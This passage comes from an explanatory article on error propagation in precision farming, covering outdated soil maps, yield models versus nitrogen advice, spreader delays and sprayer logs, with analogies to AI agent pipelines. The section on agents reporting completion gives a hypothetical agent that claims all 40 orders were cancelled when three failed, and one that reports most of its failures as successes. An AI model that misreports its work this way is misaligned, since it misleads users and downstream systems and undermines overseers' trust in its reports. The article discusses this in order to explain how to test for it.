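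Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, measured what agents do with an outdated map. Each agent had to cross a grid of 64 squares, some of them safe ice and some deadly holes. Its memory described every square, but Sun and Zhang had since changed about 14% of them, in clusters. The agent could also see the whole current grid as text, so it had all the information it needed to ignore the old map. In a third condition, the model first compared its memory with the current grid and removed the entries that it judged outdated. These are the shares of runs that ended in a hole, from 250 runs per figure:

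| Model | Old map | Old map, filtered | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

An old map that was 86% correct more than doubled GPT-4o's death rate. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the old map made much less difference to Qwen3.6-Plus. All four models were safest with no map, but partly because the current grid made the map unnecessary. However, a grower who threw away a ten-year-old map of organic matter would often have nothing to replace it.

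Agents can also miss a change that nobody states directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. An assistant then asked for a commuting plan should not suggest the bicycle. Sorting by date doesn't help, because there is no newer statement about cycling. Across 400 scenarios, the best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the answers right.

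When the old and new statements were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, Gemini correctly answered 92% of direct questions about whether the old fact still held, but rejected the old fact only 30% of the time when the question assumed it was true. Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that looks for old entries to revise whenever new information arrives. It raised the score of a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Farm software could similarly mark a nitrate test as doubtful after heavy rain, even though a rain gauge doesn't measure nitrate.

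### Setting an expiry date

How long a measurement stays usable depends on how fast the quantity drifts and how much error the next step can bear. A simple rule is:

usable life = (error the next step can bear − error on the day of measurement) ÷ drift per unit of time

Suppose the grower of the Nebraska cornfield can accept an error of 16 pounds of nitrogen per acre from any one input to the formula. For nitrate, that corresponds to an error of 2 parts per million. If nitrate drifts by 0.5 parts per million a week in spring, a perfect reading stays within that limit for four weeks. The average of the field's 16 samples, with a typical error of about 0.6, stays within it for just under three. A single sample with the error of 2.4 found in Idaho exceeds the limit on the first day, so sampling more often would not help unless the grower also took more samples at each point.

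For organic matter, 16 pounds equals about 0.57 percentage points at an expected yield of 200 bushels. If organic matter changes by 0.04 points a year, an accurate reading stays usable for about 14 years, which fits Ferguson and Hergert's advice of 10 to 20 years. The drift rates in these examples are illustrative, and a grower would have to estimate the actual rates from repeated tests. Other inputs need their own expiry dates, including the prices in a formula used to find the most profitable rate.

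Some facts, such as a person's employer, change all at once rather than drifting. For these, the time between checks should be the acceptable chance of being wrong multiplied by the average time between changes. If people change jobs every four years on average and the next step can tolerate a 5% chance of error, the agent should check again after about ten weeks. A known event, such as a news report of a merger or a storm over the field, should prompt an earlier check.

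Agents may not recognize when data is too old to use. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compares agents' decisions about when to look something up again with the preferences of human annotators. The agents sometimes relied on outdated observations and sometimes rechecked things that were unlikely to have changed, and adding timestamps did not make their decisions match the annotators' preferences. It may be safer for a program to enforce an expiry date when data passes from one system to another than to leave the decision to the agent.

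A single expiry date would not suit a whole yield map, because the pattern may last for decades on a slope but fail in a hollow after one wet spring. No expiry date would have worked for the guidance lines from 10 May 2024, because they were wrong from the first day. Their date is still useful to someone who knows about the storm, because it shows which fields to check before spraying.

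## Accurate predictions, poor recommendations

Instead of using a fixed formula like Nebraska's to turn soil data into a nitrogen rate, developers can train a model to predict the yield at every possible rate and have software pick the most profitable one. They usually judge such a model by how closely its predicted yields match the actual harvest. But a model can predict yield accurately and still lead to the wrong rate, even when all its soil data are correct and up to date.

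### The height and slope of a yield curve

A yield curve shows how grain yield changes with the nitrogen rate. It usually rises steeply and then levels off. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kilograms of grain, adding nitrogen is profitable until the next kilogram would produce less than 5 kilograms of extra grain. The most profitable rate therefore depends on the curve's slope. The curve's height, such as whether the field yields 7 or 9 tonnes per hectare, does not by itself change that rate.

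Wang and Yang (2026), in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, express profit in tonnes of grain per hectare:

profit = Y(N) − b × N ÷ 1,000

N is the nitrogen rate in kilograms per hectare (1 kg/ha is about 0.9 lb/acre), and Y(N) is the yield at that rate. The price ratio, b, is how many kilograms of grain pay for one kilogram of nitrogen. Adding the same amount to every predicted yield raises predicted profit equally at every rate, so the most profitable rate stays the same.

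Wang and Yang illustrate this with a real wheat curve and two made-up predictions, at a price ratio of 5. Prediction A is wrong by 1.50 tonnes per hectare at every rate, but its slope is right, so it leads to exactly the best rate. Prediction B is wrong by only 0.24 tonnes, but it levels off too slowly, so its recommended rate is 50 kilograms too high. This costs the grower 0.11 tonnes of grain per hectare, or about £22 with wheat at £200 a tonne.

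Some invented yields show how this can happen. Each cell gives the yield in tonnes per hectare, followed by the profit at the same price ratio:

| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | True curve | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.6 → 6.85 | 9.1 → 8.35 | 7.5 → 6.75 |
| 200 | 8.0 → **7.00** | 9.5 → **8.50** | 8.0 → 7.00 |
| 250 | 8.1 → 6.85 | 9.6 → 8.35 | 8.3 → **7.05** |
| 300 | 8.0 → 6.50 | 9.5 → 8.00 | 8.3 → 6.80 |

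Prediction B misses the true yield by an average of only 0.15 tonnes, yet the profit calculated from it peaks at 250 kilograms of fertiliser instead of 200. The extra 50 kilograms cost as much as 0.25 tonnes of grain is worth, but add only 0.1 tonnes of yield. The predicted gain is 0.3 tonnes, just enough to make the extra fertiliser look worthwhile.

Because profit changes so little near the best rate, moderate mistakes also cost little. On Wang and Yang's curves, a rate 20 kilograms off typically meant a loss of 0.023 tonnes per hectare, or about £5, and one 30 kilograms off meant a loss of 0.052 tonnes.

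### Models that learn yield but not response

A model trained to predict yield improves most by learning whatever makes yields vary most, which may not be fertiliser. In *Automating nitrogen fertiliser management for cereals (Auto-N)*, Kindred, Hatley and colleagues (2016) divided parts of six English wheat fields into 250 to 528 plots each and applied four nitrogen rates in a chessboard pattern. Yields varied by more than 2 tonnes per hectare within every field, and nitrogen was not the main cause. A model that distinguished good soil from bad might predict such yields fairly well while learning little about how the crop responds to nitrogen.

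Ordinary farm records can also cause a model to misestimate how yield responds to fertiliser. If growers put more fertiliser on their better soils, the model may attribute to the fertiliser yield that came from the soil. The agronomist Takashi Tanaka told Aarhus University that most machine learning models are very good at prediction, "but agronomic decisions are about causation."

*Causal forest approach for site-specific input management via on-farm precision experimentation* (Kakimoto, Mieno and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated fields, where researchers know the true best nitrogen rate. It compared three methods that predict yield against a causal forest, which estimates how much yield changes when the nitrogen rate changes. The causal forest recommended better nitrogen rates in every scenario, and accurate yield predictions did not guarantee accurate rate recommendations.

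Simulated fields lack the wheel tracks, overlaps and missed strips of real ones. *Can machine learning models provide accurate fertilizer recommendations?* (Tanaka, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2024) therefore used data from one season of wheat on a farm in Gifu, Japan. The farm applied different rates of two fertilisers, one just before sowing and one in early spring, and a combine measured the yield in 970 five-metre squares. The researchers trained four kinds of algorithm on each of the 255 possible combinations of eight soil properties, and each of the resulting 1,020 models recommended fertiliser rates for every square.

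The models' recommendations differed widely. Their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, ranged from 13.3 to 31.5% across the field for the first fertiliser and from 14.2 to 30.5% for the second. Random forests predicted yield best. Their average recommendations for the first fertiliser ranged from 270 to 427 kilograms per hectare, and the neural networks' from 348 to 538. Nobody could tell which were more accurate, because the best rate for each square was unknown. Some of the 1,020 models also predicted yield poorly, so this spread overstates the disagreement among the models that predicted it well.

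At some locations the recommendations clustered at the lowest and highest rates allowed. A nearly flat yield curve could cause this. Yields in the trial differed little between 222 and 444 kilograms of the spring fertiliser, and a kilogram of it cost about as much as half a kilogram of wheat. If a model predicts slightly more than half a kilogram of extra wheat per kilogram of fertiliser across the whole range, the highest rate is the most profitable, and if it predicts slightly less, the lowest rate is. Averaging the models' recommendations would then give a middle rate that few of them recommended. Going from the lowest rate to the highest costs about $133 per hectare in fertiliser.

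More soil data would not necessarily settle the matter. Tanaka and colleagues cite Kakimoto's finding that redundant or closely related inputs can make a yield model underestimate the effect of nitrogen, but omitting an important input can also distort the estimate. The models' estimates of the gain from variable-rate application also range from $150 to $660 per hectare, a wide range for a farmer deciding whether to buy the equipment.

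### Testing advice on 892 yield curves

Wang and Yang could check recommendations against outcomes because they used two English experiments where wheat has been grown side by side at several nitrogen rates for decades. Broadbalk, the world's oldest fertiliser experiment, supplied 402 curves from harvests between 1968 and 2022. Woburn, on lighter soil, supplied 490 curves, which they used only for testing. For each curve, they calculated the most profitable nitrogen rate at a range of price ratios and the profit lost by applying any other rate.

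These curves are still estimates. Both authors also worked on the November 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues about the fertiliser system that uses Gemini. That paper draws on the same 892 curves and reports that 122 of the Broadbalk curves come from seasons when the highest rate was 192 kilograms, so their upper ends are extrapolations. The most profitable rate at Broadbalk is often above 200 kilograms, which is beyond the measured range of those curves.

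The test covered six models. Two were simple averages of past curves, and the others were ridge regression, a Gaussian process, a random forest and TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables of data. Each model predicted one year's curves from the data for all the other years. Wang and Yang compared the resulting advice with RB209, the standard British fertiliser guide, which bases its rates on the soil, the previous crop and the expected yield.

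At price ratios of 6 or less, which cover normal times, all six models lost more profit than RB209. The models that predicted yield most accurately did not give the best advice. The rank correlation between yield accuracy and profit loss was 0.09, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, so this is weak evidence that accuracy and good advice are unrelated in general.

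Wang and Yang also tested a hybrid that starts from RB209 and adds a reduced version of the model's correction. These are the results for about 340 Broadbalk curves over the whole range of price ratios:

| Source of advice | Median loss (t/ha) | Average error in rate (kg/ha) | Curves losing over 0.3 t/ha |
|---|---|---|---|
| RB209 | 0.035 | +6 | 42 |
| Ridge regression | 0.070 | +25 | 62 |
| Hybrid | 0.033 | +1 | 37 |

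The hybrid's median is so close to RB209's that Wang and Yang describe it only as no worse.

TabPFN's yield predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual yields at Broadbalk, according to Wang and colleagues. But that figure pools yields at zero, 144 and 288 kilograms of nitrogen, and it is high partly because any model can learn that unfertilised wheat yields far less. The spread of the errors grew from 0.60 tonnes per hectare without nitrogen to 1.49 tonnes at the highest rate, so the model was least reliable near the top of the yield response curve, where the best nitrogen rate usually lies. Its advice led to a median loss of 0.13 tonnes per hectare in a typical season, but the loss reached 2 to 3 tonnes in 2002 and 2022.

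Measuring the error in the recommended rate would have been a poor substitute for measuring profit. When Wang and Yang removed a single observation from a curve and refitted it, the best rate typically moved by 23 kilograms. A test that required models to come within 20 kilograms of the best rate would therefore probably fail even a perfect model.

### Why the standard advice did so well

RB209 performed best, but not because it found the right rate for each field. Wang and colleagues cite the six fields of Kindred and colleagues, where RB209 recommended 190 to 210 kilograms per hectare and the measured optima ranged from 10 to 322. In a separate set of 53 trials, Kindred and colleagues found that RB209 rates explained only about 4% of the variation in the best rate. Using a soil test for mineral nitrogen raised this to 40%, and estimating each crop's nitrogen demand as well raised it to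 55%.

A nearly constant rate can still do well if it is close to the average optimum, because most fields then lose little, though it will be too high for a field that needs only 10 kilograms. A model that varies the rate can improve on a constant one only if it makes the changes in the right places. Kindred and colleagues mention an earlier series of trials in which one fixed rate for every site was off by an average of 12 kilograms, against 23 for an older version of the standard advice. Broadbalk also suits a fixed rate better than a set of commercial farms would, because all its curves come from one field.

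Even a perfect yield forecast would not have shown which fields needed more nitrogen. Across the 53 trials, the best nitrogen rate had almost no relationship with the yield at that rate (r² = 0.01). In the chessboard fields, high-yielding areas needed more nitrogen but also tended to get more from the soil, which partly offset the extra need. *The nitrogen fertilizer conundrum* (Thorburn, Biggs and colleagues, 2024) cites several other studies with similar results. These findings cast doubt on the Nebraska formula, which raises the rate almost in proportion to expected yield.

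### Advice that ignores prices

The best rate also changes with prices, even if the yield curve stays the same. In July 2022, nitrogen in Britain cost £2.44 per kilogram and wheat £0.28, a price ratio of 8.7. Between January 2020 and January 2023, the ratio rose from 4.1 to 10.7, which lowered the typical best rate at Broadbalk from 219 to 174 kilograms per hectare. Wang and Yang kept RB209's rate at 219 throughout. The median loss from using that rate was 0.058 tonnes per hectare at a ratio of 5 and 0.246 tonnes at 12, a ratio slightly above the highest they observed.

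At ratios of 7 and above, the machine learning models began to beat this fixed rate. But the comparison is partly unfair to the standard advice. The software that turned the models' curves into rates used the current price ratio, while the fixed rate was not adjusted for price, even though RB209's publisher, the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), provides adjustments. Growers can enter fertiliser and grain prices in AHDB's *Nitrogen fertiliser adjustment calculator for cereals and oilseeds*, which the British government still recommended to farmers in Defra's *Planning your fertiliser and nutrient use* (2026). RB209 itself contains the extended price tables, according to AHDB's *Adjusting N rates and alternative fertiliser management options*. Wang and Yang mention the 2022 price revision but did not test the adjusted advice, which might remove much of the models' advantage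 when nitrogen is expensive.

### Correcting the advice instead of the model

Wang and Yang next tried twelve changes to a system that used TabPFN. Five changed the model, its inputs or the way it combined predictions, and none gave a reliable gain. Adding weather data, for example, increased the profit loss by 13%. The other seven left the model unchanged and adjusted its recommendations.

One adjustment, damping, moves each recommendation part of the way towards an average, such as the average for the same section of the field. Another, a shift, adds the same amount to every recommendation. For example, if the model recommends 260 kilograms where the section average is 220, damping by half gives 240, and a shift of −10 then gives 230.

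Damping towards the section average increased the loss by 15% and a shift alone increased it by 2%, but the two together cut it by 24%. Perhaps the errors left after damping mostly went in the same direction, so a shift could remove them. Disagreement among the six models is itself a warning sign, but further limiting corrections where they disagreed made almost no difference. The final loss was 0.061 tonnes per hectare instead of 0.080, a saving worth only £3 to £5 per hectare.

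That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because it is the best result of twelve attempts on the same harvests. The planned test across seasons found no significant improvement (p = 0.70). The case for the method therefore depends largely on Woburn, where Wang and Yang applied the correction without retuning it.

In their August paper, the median loss at Woburn fell 43%, from 0.074 to 0.042 tonnes per hectare (p = 0.034). In November, Wang and colleagues reported a drop of 24%, from 0.070 to 0.053 tonnes, which was far from significant (p = 0.79). The correction helped in 24 of the 43 seasons, only slightly more than half, and in the drought of 1976 it raised the loss from 0.26 to 0.47 tonnes.

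Part of the difference may come from what each test compared. Wang and Yang do not state whether their Woburn test compared individual curves or whole seasons. Wang and colleagues compared seasons, using the median cost for each. Curves from the same year share the same weather, so 490 curves from 43 seasons provide much less evidence than 490 independent curves would.

The corrections also seem to have been different, because only one of them depended on field groups. Wang and Yang moved each recommendation towards the average for its field group. When they shuffled the group labels, the whole gain disappeared, and they concluded that the groups carried real information about the fields. Wang and colleagues had no group averages for a new site, so they used a single overall average. They suggest that the method transferred to Woburn because it contains no site-specific knowledge.

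The November test is the better guide for growers, because they will face new weather each season. Nobody has yet shown by that test that the correction works at a new site. The finding that better predictions didn't help is also limited, because Wang and Yang tried only a few changes to one model. A model that learned the slope more accurately might do better.

### Scoring a component by the decision it leads to

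The same problem arises wherever one component makes a prediction and the next uses it to choose an action. The survey *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) calls this arrangement the dominant approach in many applications. According to the survey, Elmachtoub and Grigas showed that small prediction errors can cause large decision errors.

*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) gives an example from systems that choose between AI models. At each step, the router either stops with the current answer or continues to another model. Suppose the true value of stopping is 0.5 and the true value of continuing is 0.6. If the router predicts 0.5 for stopping and 0.4 for continuing, the total squared error is 0.04 and it wrongly stops. If it predicts 0.65 for stopping and 0.75 for continuing, the total squared error is larger, at 0.045, but it correctly continues because, as with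 the yield curves, an equal error in every option doesn't change which one ranks highest.

Accuracy still has value. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) proves that, for the decisions it studies, making an error larger in the same direction never reduces the loss. Shrinking all of a model's errors in proportion is therefore safe. Comparing models is risky when they make different kinds of errors, such as when one gets the height of a yield curve wrong and another gets the slope wrong.

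Scores for written output can mislead in a similar way. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) tests several AI systems that recommend one of five actions. Among the baseline systems, the one that made the worst decisions got the highest score from DeepEval, an automatic tool for grading language-model output, because the tool rewarded the neat format of its answers. Two other systems in the test scored well on both writing and decisions.

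A score based on decisions can also leave out an important outcome. In field trials in 2024–25, Wang and colleagues compared their model's nitrogen plan with standard practice at five sites. The plan used less nitrogen without a significant loss of yield, but grain protein was lower at all five sites, significantly at four. At one site it fell from 12.12% to 10.15%. The profit formula doesn't account for the protein that millers require.

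Scoring a component this way requires knowing what resulted from its output. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) notes that the direct method, running the downstream task with each prediction, can be hard to do at scale. A firm that supplies yield predictions may never see the harvest or the grain price. Even the grower, who sees both, usually learns only what the chosen rate produced.

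Kindred and colleagues suggest that growers apply about 60 kilograms more nitrogen per hectare than normal to one strip and 60 less to another. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs five times as much as a kilogram of grain, each 60 kilograms must add at least 0.3 tonnes of grain per hectare to pay for itself. If the extra nitrogen adds only 0.1 tonnes and the reduced rate loses 0.5 tonnes, the field's normal rate was about right for that season. Growers can use these strips to test the field's average rate, which matters more than fine adjustments within the field. Kindred and colleagues concluded that even perfect variable-rate advice would bring only modest gains if the average was already right.

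Developers of agent chains can run a similar test by giving downstream agents several versions of one agent's output, but they still need a way to tell which final action was best.

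## From recommendation to machine: when the action differs from the instruction

A well-chosen rate helps only if the machine applies it in the right place. Machines take time to change their rate, and many apply a single rate across a strip several metres wide, so the amount that reaches the soil can differ substantially from the prescription. The machine's log of what it applied can also be wrong.

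### How a controller follows a map

When GPS shows that the machine has entered a new zone, the controller adjusts a valve or a motor. The new flow then has to travel through the machine before it reaches the ground. The delay is the time between when the rate should start to change and when it does. The transition time is how long the change then takes.

Fulton, Shearer and colleagues (2005), in *Rate Response Assessment from Various Granular VRT Applicators*, measured both for four fertiliser spreaders. They laid out a grid of up to 225 pans across the boundary between two zones, drove a spreader over it and weighed the potash in each pan. Spreaders A and B were spinner spreaders, which throw fertiliser from rotating discs. C and D were pneumatic, which means they blow it through tubes along a boom. Each cell below gives the result for an increase in rate, then for a decrease:

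| Spreader | Speed (km/h) | Delay (s) | Transition time (s) | Midpoint of change (s after boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.4 | 2.3 / 1.2 | 4.8 / 7.5 | 4.7 / 5.0 |
| B | 14.5 | −0.9 / −3.4 | 3.6 / 6.8 | 0.9 / 0.0 |
| C | 9.5 | 2.3 / 1.8 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 2.5 / 2.0 |
| D | 12.9 | 0.1 / −4.9 | 6.6 / 12.4 | 3.4 / 1.3 |

A negative delay means that the change began before the boundary. The last column is the delay plus half the transition time.

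Spreader C travelled at 2.6 metres per second, so with a delay of 2.3 seconds, the first 6 metres of a new zone received the previous zone's rate. When the rate was supposed to rise from 112 to 336 kilograms per hectare, that strip got a third of the map's rate. At twice the speed, the strip would be 12 metres long.

Software can correct for a delay with a look-ahead time, using the rate for the place the machine will reach a few seconds later. For C, Fulton and colleagues suggest about two seconds. Rate increases would then start 0.3 seconds late and decreases 0.2 seconds early, an error of less than a metre.

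The software available at the time accepted only one look-ahead time. Fulton and colleagues concluded that the other three spreaders might need two, because their increases and decreases began at different points. But they also say a slow change should ideally be split between the two zones. By that standard, a single look-ahead time of nearly five seconds would suit spreader A, since the midpoints of its increases and decreases almost coincide. These midpoints are rough, because some of the measured times could be off by more than three seconds either way. No look-ahead time would speed up the change itself, and A's decreases took 42.5 metres, two-thirds of a typical 63-metre zone.

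These spreaders are more than 20 years old, but Southeast Farm Press still gives three to five seconds as the usual time for a rate change on modern ones. Sprayers can be quicker. John Deere gives an average reaction time of one second for its self-propelled sprayers and tells operators to measure the delay by pressing the master switch and timing how long the liquid takes to hit the crop. A machine that works from sensors has less room to correct for delay, because it can't adjust in advance for anything beyond their range.

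Software can also alter a map before the controller uses it. Spreader D needed its map in a special format, and the conversion added an intermediate rate at the boundary between zones. This probably contributed to D's long transition times, but Fulton and colleagues could not separate the conversion's effect from the machine's.

Some maps do not load at all. *Droner og sted-specifik bekæmpelse af tidsler før kornhøst* (Rasmussen, Nielsen and Olsen, 2020), a report for the Danish environmental agency on using drone maps to spray thistles, describes a sprayer terminal that could not load a map until the researchers deleted the file describing the map's coordinate system. They also tried three ways of producing maps in ISOXML, a format meant to be a common standard, but none worked on that sprayer. A map that fails to load is an obvious problem, but an operator may never notice that a conversion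 has changed the rates.

### What reached the ground

Fulton also put pans in working fields to compare the fertiliser that landed with the prescription. The comparison used R², the share of the variation in the amount landing in the pans that a straight-line relationship with the prescribed amount explains. Fulton, Shearer and colleagues (2003), in *Simulation of Fixed– and Variable–Rate Application of Granular Materials*, found values of 0.16 and 0.21 in two Kentucky fields treated with spreader A. Fulton (2003), in *A Spatial Model for Evaluating Variable-Rate Fertilizer Application Accuracy*, reports values from 0.24 to 0.81 in ten fields treated with B or C. In six of the ten, the prescription explained about half of the variation or less.

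Spreader C changed rates fastest, yet it produced both the best and the worst of the ten results. Some of its tubes were blocked in the worst field. In the best field, the driver left too little space between passes, so they overlapped and the crop got too much. Where a pan in that field received 300 kilograms per hectare, the map had prescribed about 200 on average.

R² did not reveal this error because it measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. A spreader that applied exactly double the prescribed rate everywhere would still have a perfect R² of 1. In another field, spreader B had a lower R² of 0.75, but the amounts in the pans were much closer to the prescribed rates.

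The width of the zones also caused errors. In one field the zones were 63.6 metres wide and spreader B covered 18.3 metres per pass, so each zone took about three and a half passes. The fourth pass straddled two zones, but the spreader could apply only one rate across its width. On one such pass it dropped potash in a zone that should have received none. Fulton suggests making each zone's width a multiple of the spreader's working width.

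Changes in speed also cause errors, even when the prescribed rate is the same across the whole field. If a tractor speeds up from 10 to 12 kilometres an hour, the ground gets 17% too little fertiliser until the controller raises the flow.

### Ten tests with red dye

Spot spraying requires more precise control because the sprayer has to switch on and off over small patches of weeds. In *A new method to estimate the spatial correlation between planned and actual patch spraying*, Rasmussen, Azim and colleagues (2020) tested this control in ten experiments with four commercial sprayers on Danish stubble fields. They sprayed red food dye instead of herbicide, photographed the ground from a drone and laid the prescription map over the pictures to see which target areas the sprayer had missed and what it had sprayed outside them.

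Three of the sprayers had booms divided into three-metre sections, each of which switches on or off as a unit. On the fourth, every nozzle switched separately, which made the sections half a metre wide. In this summary of the Danish report's results, both percentages are shares of the target area on the map:

| Section width | Speed (km/h) | Experiments | Target area missed | Extra area sprayed |
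|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 6–8 | 4 | 4–11% | 42–106% |
| 0.5 m | 4–4.5 | 3 | 15–23% | 7–8% |
| 0.5 m | 2.5–3 | 3 | 8–11% | 2–4% |

On average, the sprayers with three-metre sections missed 6% of the target area and sprayed an extra area equal to 81% of it. The sprayer with half-metre sections missed 14% and sprayed an extra 5%. For every 100 square metres of target, the wide sections therefore sprayed 94 square metres correctly and 81 unnecessarily, a total of 175. The narrow ones sprayed 86 correctly and 5 unnecessarily, a total of 91. The wide sections would have wasted 46% of their herbicide rather than 81%, because the 81% is a share of the target area, not of the total area sprayed.

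Most of the waste came from geometry. A three-metre section that passes over a target one metre square sprays at least three square metres, and if the target lies across two sections, they spray at least six. Smaller targets have more edge relative to their area, so they should lead to proportionally more waste. The results fit this pattern. The extra area was 42% where the targets averaged about 157 square metres and around 100% where they averaged 74, although the sprayers and the shapes of the targets also differed.

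The narrow sections missed more because the sprayer's terminal was too slow. A 24-metre boom has eight three-metre sections but 48 half-metre ones, and when many nozzles had to open in quick succession, some opened late. Rasmussen and colleagues found that the terminal could not keep up at the normal speed of six to eight kilometres an hour, or even at about four. Slowing to under three reduced both kinds of error, but at that speed a sprayer takes more than twice as long to cover a field. The same machine kept up at normal speed when they set it to switch three metres at a time.

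A grower therefore has to weigh wasted herbicide against missed weeds. The extra spray around a patch provides a margin for position errors and may kill weeds that the map missed. This margin is valuable when surviving weeds could spread resistance, but it may cost too much when the herbicide is expensive and a few thistles do little harm. A faster terminal, which the manufacturer was already developing, might also change the choice between narrow and wide sections. The experiments tested only these machines at these speeds, so they don't establish a fixed limit for half-metre sections.

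### Errors in the machine's log

Rasmussen and colleagues also compared the sprayers' logs with the drone pictures and found that the logs overstated the sprayed area by 24%. If a sprayer treated 10 hectares of a 20-hectare field, a log with the same error would show 12.4 hectares, and a grower who relied on it would think that spot spraying had saved 38% of the herbicide rather than 50%. One possible reason is that a log may record when the terminal told a nozzle to open, even if the nozzle opened late.

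Fertiliser logs have a similar weakness, because they record how much fertiliser went through the metering device but not where it landed. They don't show overlap between passes or an uneven spread. They also record the position of the GPS antenna, which on spreader B was 4.9 metres from the point used to locate the spread. Fulton and colleagues combined the logs with each spreader's measured spread pattern to estimate what had reached the ground. This raised R² from 0.16 to 0.45 in the first field and from 0.21 to 0.58 in the second.

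Fulton's corrected logs matched the pans better than the prescription map did in six of eight later fields, equally well in one and worse in one. This comparison somewhat favors the logs, because Fulton tried several antenna distances and reported the best fit for each field. The tie was in the field with the blocked tubes, where the log didn't show the blockage because it was downstream of the metering device.

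A wrong log can mislead anyone who uses it to plan the next season. Suppose a log shows that one strip received 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and the next received 200, and that the second yielded 400 kilograms more grain per hectare. Each extra kilogram of nitrogen seems to have added 4 kilograms of grain. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kilograms of grain, the extra fertiliser seems not to have paid for itself.

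But suppose the strips actually received 130 and 170 kilograms because of slow rate changes and overlapping spread. Then each extra kilogram added 10 kilograms of grain, and the extra fertiliser was well worth buying. A yield model trained on the log would underestimate the response to nitrogen, even if the harvest data were perfect.

Despite these errors, logs can help explain why a machine missed its target rate. Software can compare the prescribed and logged rates at every point and check whether the machine had just crossed into a new zone, was changing speed, or was starting or finishing a pass. If most rate errors come just after a zone boundary, a better look-ahead time may help, and if most come after changes in speed, the driver can try to keep a steadier pace. This only works for errors that appear in the log, so a grower still needs pans or dye to find the others.

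### When an AI agent reports that it has finished

A language-model agent also produces a record of its work, often just a sentence saying the task is complete. It bases this record on its instructions, its earlier steps and the messages its tools returned, any of which can differ from what happened. For example, an email program may return "accepted" when it has only queued a message.

Suppose a company asks an agent to cancel 40 orders. The ordering system cancels 37, and the other three requests time out. If the agent reports that it cancelled all 40, a second agent may refund every customer while the warehouse still ships three orders. The order database would show the mistake, but the second agent has read only the report. If the company also saves the report in the agents' memory, the false statement can affect later jobs, much as the outdated maps misled agents in Sun and Zhang's experiment.

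If a sprayer log always overstated the area by 24%, the grower could easily correct it by dividing every figure by 1.24. An agent's false report that a task is complete cannot be corrected this way. Someone has to find out which of the 40 orders are still open, and they cannot do that from the agent's report alone.

The equivalent of the dye test is to run the agent on a copy of the system and compare its report with the final state of the database. As with the sprayers, the result depends on the denominator. An agent might attempt 100 tasks and complete 80, then report success on 78 of those and on 17 of the 20 it failed. Of its 95 reports of success, 18% would be false, and this figure matters to a downstream agent deciding whether to trust one. But the agent would have reported 85% of its failures as successes, so a manager who waits for it to report problems would hear about only three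 of the 20.

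## When errors grow along a chain and when they fade

The rate at which fertiliser reaches the ground contains errors from the soil test, the yield forecast and the machine. Some of these errors cancel and others build up, depending largely on whether they have a common cause and on what each step does with its input.

### Adding up errors from different sources

Take an invented rule that recommends 25 kilograms of nitrogen for every tonne of expected yield, minus the nitrogen that the soil will supply:

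rate = 25 × yield − soil supply

If the grower expects 9 tonnes per hectare and the soil supplies 60 kilograms, the rate is 165 kilograms. Suppose the typical error (standard deviation) is 0.8 tonnes for the yield forecast and 20 kilograms for the estimate of soil supply. The rule multiplies the yield error by 25, so each input contributes a typical error of 20 kilograms to the rate.

Independent errors often partly cancel, so the total is less than 40. To combine them, square each contribution, add the squares and take the square root:

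typical error in the rate = √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 kg/ha

If the two errors tend to occur together, the sum needs another term. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to +1, and its term has a minus sign here because the rule subtracts soil supply:

typical error in the rate = √(20² + 20² − 2 × correlation × 20 × 20)

A correlation of +0.5 lowers the typical error to 20 kilograms. This could happen if a forecaster overrates a field's soil and so overestimates both its yield, which raises the rate, and its nitrogen supply, which lowers it. A correlation of −0.5 raises the typical error to 35 kilograms. An unexpectedly wet winter could have this effect, because it washes nitrogen out of the soil but leaves more water for the crop. The forecaster then expects too much soil nitrogen and too little yield, and both mistakes lower the rate.

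The same method works for other formulas. Each input's multiplier is the formula's slope, or how much the output changes per unit change in that input. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2023) calls this method the law of propagation of uncertainty.

The slopes give exact answers only for straight-line rules. The Nebraska formula multiplies expected yield by organic matter, so errors in the two interact. In the cornfield example, if expected yield is 20 bushels too high and organic matter is half a percentage point too high, using the slopes gives a rate 4.4 pounds too high, while the formula gives a rate 3 pounds too high. That difference hardly matters, but the method can fail badly if a rule has a cap or a sudden jump. It is then safer to run the rule thousands of times with random errors in the inputs.

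The machine adds its own error. If it is typically off by 10%, or 16.5 kilograms on a rate of 165, the total error rises from 28 to 33 kilograms, assuming the errors are independent. Their squares add, so even a perfect machine would lower the total by only 5 kilograms.

### Errors that a component leaves out

A 10% machine error is larger when the prescribed rate is higher, which the calculation above ignores. The law of total variance allows for it. The variance of an outcome is the average variance within each case plus the variance between the averages of the cases:

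Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

Here X is the prescribed rate, Y is the amount the machine applies, and E means an average. The machine's variance at a given prescribed rate is (0.1 × rate)², which averages about 280 over the likely rates. The variance of the prescribed rate is 800. The total variance is 1,080, and its square root is still about 33, so the simpler calculation was good enough.

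The law also shows that a component understates its error if it treats its input as exact. Suppose a model's recommendation has a typical error of 20 kilograms when the soil value is exact, and errors in the soil value independently contribute another 20. The true typical error is 28, but a model that treats the soil value as exact would report 20. In a chain of five such components that each add an independent error of 20 and pass on earlier errors unchanged, the last would still report 20, but its true typical error would be 45.

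### What averages out over a field

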